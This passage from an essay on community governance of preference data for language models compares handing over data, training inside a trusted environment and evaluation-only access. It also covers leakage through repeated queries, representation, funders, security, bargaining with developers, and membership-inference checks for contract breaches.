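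None of these projects governed preference data for a language model, and there is no well-known case of a trust that has. The closest examples concern speech, which a community may want many people to hear. Preference records can contain opinions that contributors want to keep from their neighbours, so the success of a language archive is only partial evidence that the same approach would work for preference data.

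### A request for 5,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to give better medical advice to a religious minority of 1,000 people. It sends a local association 5,000 prompts, each with two answers. The association recruits 200 members, who judge 25 pairs each and add comments. The association now has to decide how much of this data to give the developer.

If the association hands over the file, the developer receives the choices and whatever else the association leaves in. A careful association would first remove comments, profiles and the codes that link each member's 25 choices. The remaining rows would still be enough to train a reward model, but the developer could no longer check whether, say, older women disagreed with younger ones. After the handover, the association relies on its contract, and any copy could reach a court, a thief or a new owner of the company.

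The association can train the model in its own computing environment. The developer sends a model and training code, and the association runs the code, checks the result and releases only the trained model. Health researchers work in a similar way in trusted research environments, which Research Data Scotland's *DARE UK Driver Projects* describes as highly secure systems that give approved researchers access to sensitive data. British researchers have written a standard specification for these environments, according to DARE UK (2024).

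The comments and profiles stay with the community, but the released model still contains information learned from them. Outsiders could try to use the model to infer whether a particular person's data was used in training (membership inference) or to learn about the group as a whole (group inference). Adding noise during training would help mainly against membership inference.

Developers may also refuse to put a valuable model on a small charity's server. The association could instead train a small open reward model, keep it, and use it to score answers that the developer sends. Nobody else would have the reward model at first, but a developer that collected enough scores could train a copy, so the association would need to limit how many answers it scores.

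The association can keep members' individual choices to itself and return only evaluation results. The developer already has the answer pairs, so it can send a list showing which answer its model favours in each one. The association needs only a spreadsheet to compare the list with members' choices, and it then reports the overall result, for example that the model agreed with members 62% of the time.

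Even a single percentage can leak information if the developer can request it repeatedly. If the developer changes its entry for one pair and resubmits the list, the agreement rate rises or falls by 0.02 percentage points (one in 5,000), which reveals the member's choice for that pair. The association can make this much harder by rounding to a whole percentage and accepting only a few submissions.

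Rounding loses little accuracy, because the digits that the association withholds mostly reflect chance. If all 5,000 choices were independent, the standard error of the 62% figure would be about 0.7 points. Choices by the same person tend to be related, and a correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the standard error to about 1.3 points.

| Option | What leaves | What the developer can do with it | What the association can still stop |
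|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the file | Choices, plus any comments and profiles left in | Train and test any model | Little, except through its contract |
| Train inside | A trained model | Use or study that model | New training on the records |
| Evaluate only | A few percentages | Find out how well its model fits the group | All training on the choices, and further tests |

Evaluation helps the developer least. From a score of 62%, the developer can tell that the model often disagrees with members, but not what they would prefer. The association could add a page of written advice, which its members could correct before it went out. It could also begin with evaluation and allow training only if the score is poor and the developer commits to acting on it. The community would then not be exposed just to improve a model that already serves it well.

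### Who speaks for the community?

A community body may not represent everyone whose data it controls, which is a problem both when it consents to collection and afterwards. Carnegie Endowment (2024) emphasises that the groups involved in African language data have distinct and often conflicting interests. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* reports that Omino distinguishes the people who keep a language alive from those who build datasets in it. Engineers who share a community's language may still disagree with its other members about selling the data.

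Delacroix and Lawrence propose having many data trusts, so that a person who dislikes one can take her data to another. This could work for a large population, but a community of 1,000 may support only one trust, and leaving it could reveal that a member disagrees with her neighbours. Elections, published decisions and a right to withdraw records privately would help such a community more. These measures would not make a trust perfectly representative, but they would give it some mandate from the community, which a developer deciding alone does not have.

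Leaders can also use their control of the data to benefit themselves. An association might accept an AI developer's money for a new building and agree to weak conditions in return. A trust offers some protection because members can sue trustees who put their own interests first. In a tribe or charity, protection depends largely on whether members can see the contract and remove the people who signed it.

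Funders can have as much influence as leaders. Okorie told Tarkowski that funders have enormous power over African datasets and typically require release under CC0, a tool that gives up nearly all copyright control. A body that accepts those terms can impose few conditions of its own. Te Hiku relies heavily on the state, and its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also chairs the national network of iwi radio stations. The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho's vision for Māori news* reports that the network considered suing over a possible loss of government funding. The network did not simply comply with a funder it depended on, but a smaller body might not risk such a dispute. Having several funders, none with a veto over access, would reduce the pressure to comply.

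### Does a community store create a new target?

It may be easier to steal data from a community body than from a large developer. A community body probably has fewer security staff, and it often holds members' names as well as their opinions.

The body can reduce this risk by deleting the link between names and ratings once it has paid people, but they can then no longer withdraw their records. It can also avoid storing the data centrally. Kukutai describes Āhau, a Māori company whose software keeps family histories encrypted on users' own devices or on a computer that their kinship group runs, so the company has no copy to lose. A similar system for preference data would make training slower and more complicated, but it would suit evaluation, since each device could report its owner's agreement rate.

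Courts and governments can demand records from a community body as well as from a developer. The community body has more reason than the developer to resist, but less money for lawyers. Some tribes can also claim sovereign immunity. In 2012, a US federal appeals court held that this immunity protected the Oglala Sioux Tribe from a subpoena in a private lawsuit between other parties. The ruling does not give tribes the same protection against the federal government, and charities have no such immunity.

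### Bargaining with a large developer

If the association refuses a developer's terms, the developer can avoid the association's conditions by recruiting members of the same faith through a crowdwork platform, though the sample may be less representative. In *Plural AI Data Alignment*, Vincent argues that an AI system is aligned with a group only if its members know where their data goes and can redirect it. Vincent recommends organisations that act for many contributors, because individuals lack the time, but concedes that this approach is not very useful if one developer dominates.

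A community has the most bargaining power when its data is scarce and several developers want it. It can also offer public approval, which a crowdwork platform cannot sell. A hospital, for example, might prefer a chatbot that a patient group has tested and endorsed. But approval has value only if the group sometimes withholds it. Peter and Devlin relay a warning about "participation-washing", in which a company uses the appearance of inclusion to hide how little influence participants have. A community body could guard against this by requiring the developer to publish the evaluation score and say what it changed in response.

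Communities could bargain better together. If ten patient groups adopted the same minimum conditions, a developer could not avoid those conditions by moving from one group to the next. The groups would need legal advice, however, because competition law may restrict agreements on price. A law that required developers to deal with a community body before using the community's name would help more than any contract, since it would also bind companies that recruited contributors elsewhere.

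### Control after training

A community can use a contract to control a model trained on its data, which matters because deleting the data does not undo the training. The contract can ban the model's sale or publication, or require the developer to retire it after two years. These terms work only while the developer has the only copy, because people who never signed the contract can keep using a published model.

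The association might be able to detect some breaches with the same membership test that attackers use, which requires complete records that the association has. If it gave the developer 5,000 comparisons and kept back another 1,000 collected in the same way, it could check whether another of the developer's models fitted the 5,000 unusually well compared with the 1,000.

A signal that reveals almost nothing about one record can be meaningful across thousands. If the records were independent and the model had never seen any of them, chance would typically move the AUROC (the measure of how well the test separates the two sets) by about 0.01 from 0.5. The 0.52 that Feng and colleagues often found for models trained with proximal policy optimization would be about two standard errors above chance, enough to raise suspicion but not to prove anything. Their results of 0.9 or more for direct preference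 optimization on Stack Exchange data would be overwhelming evidence. The association would need precise probabilities from the model, so the test would work best on models that anyone can download.
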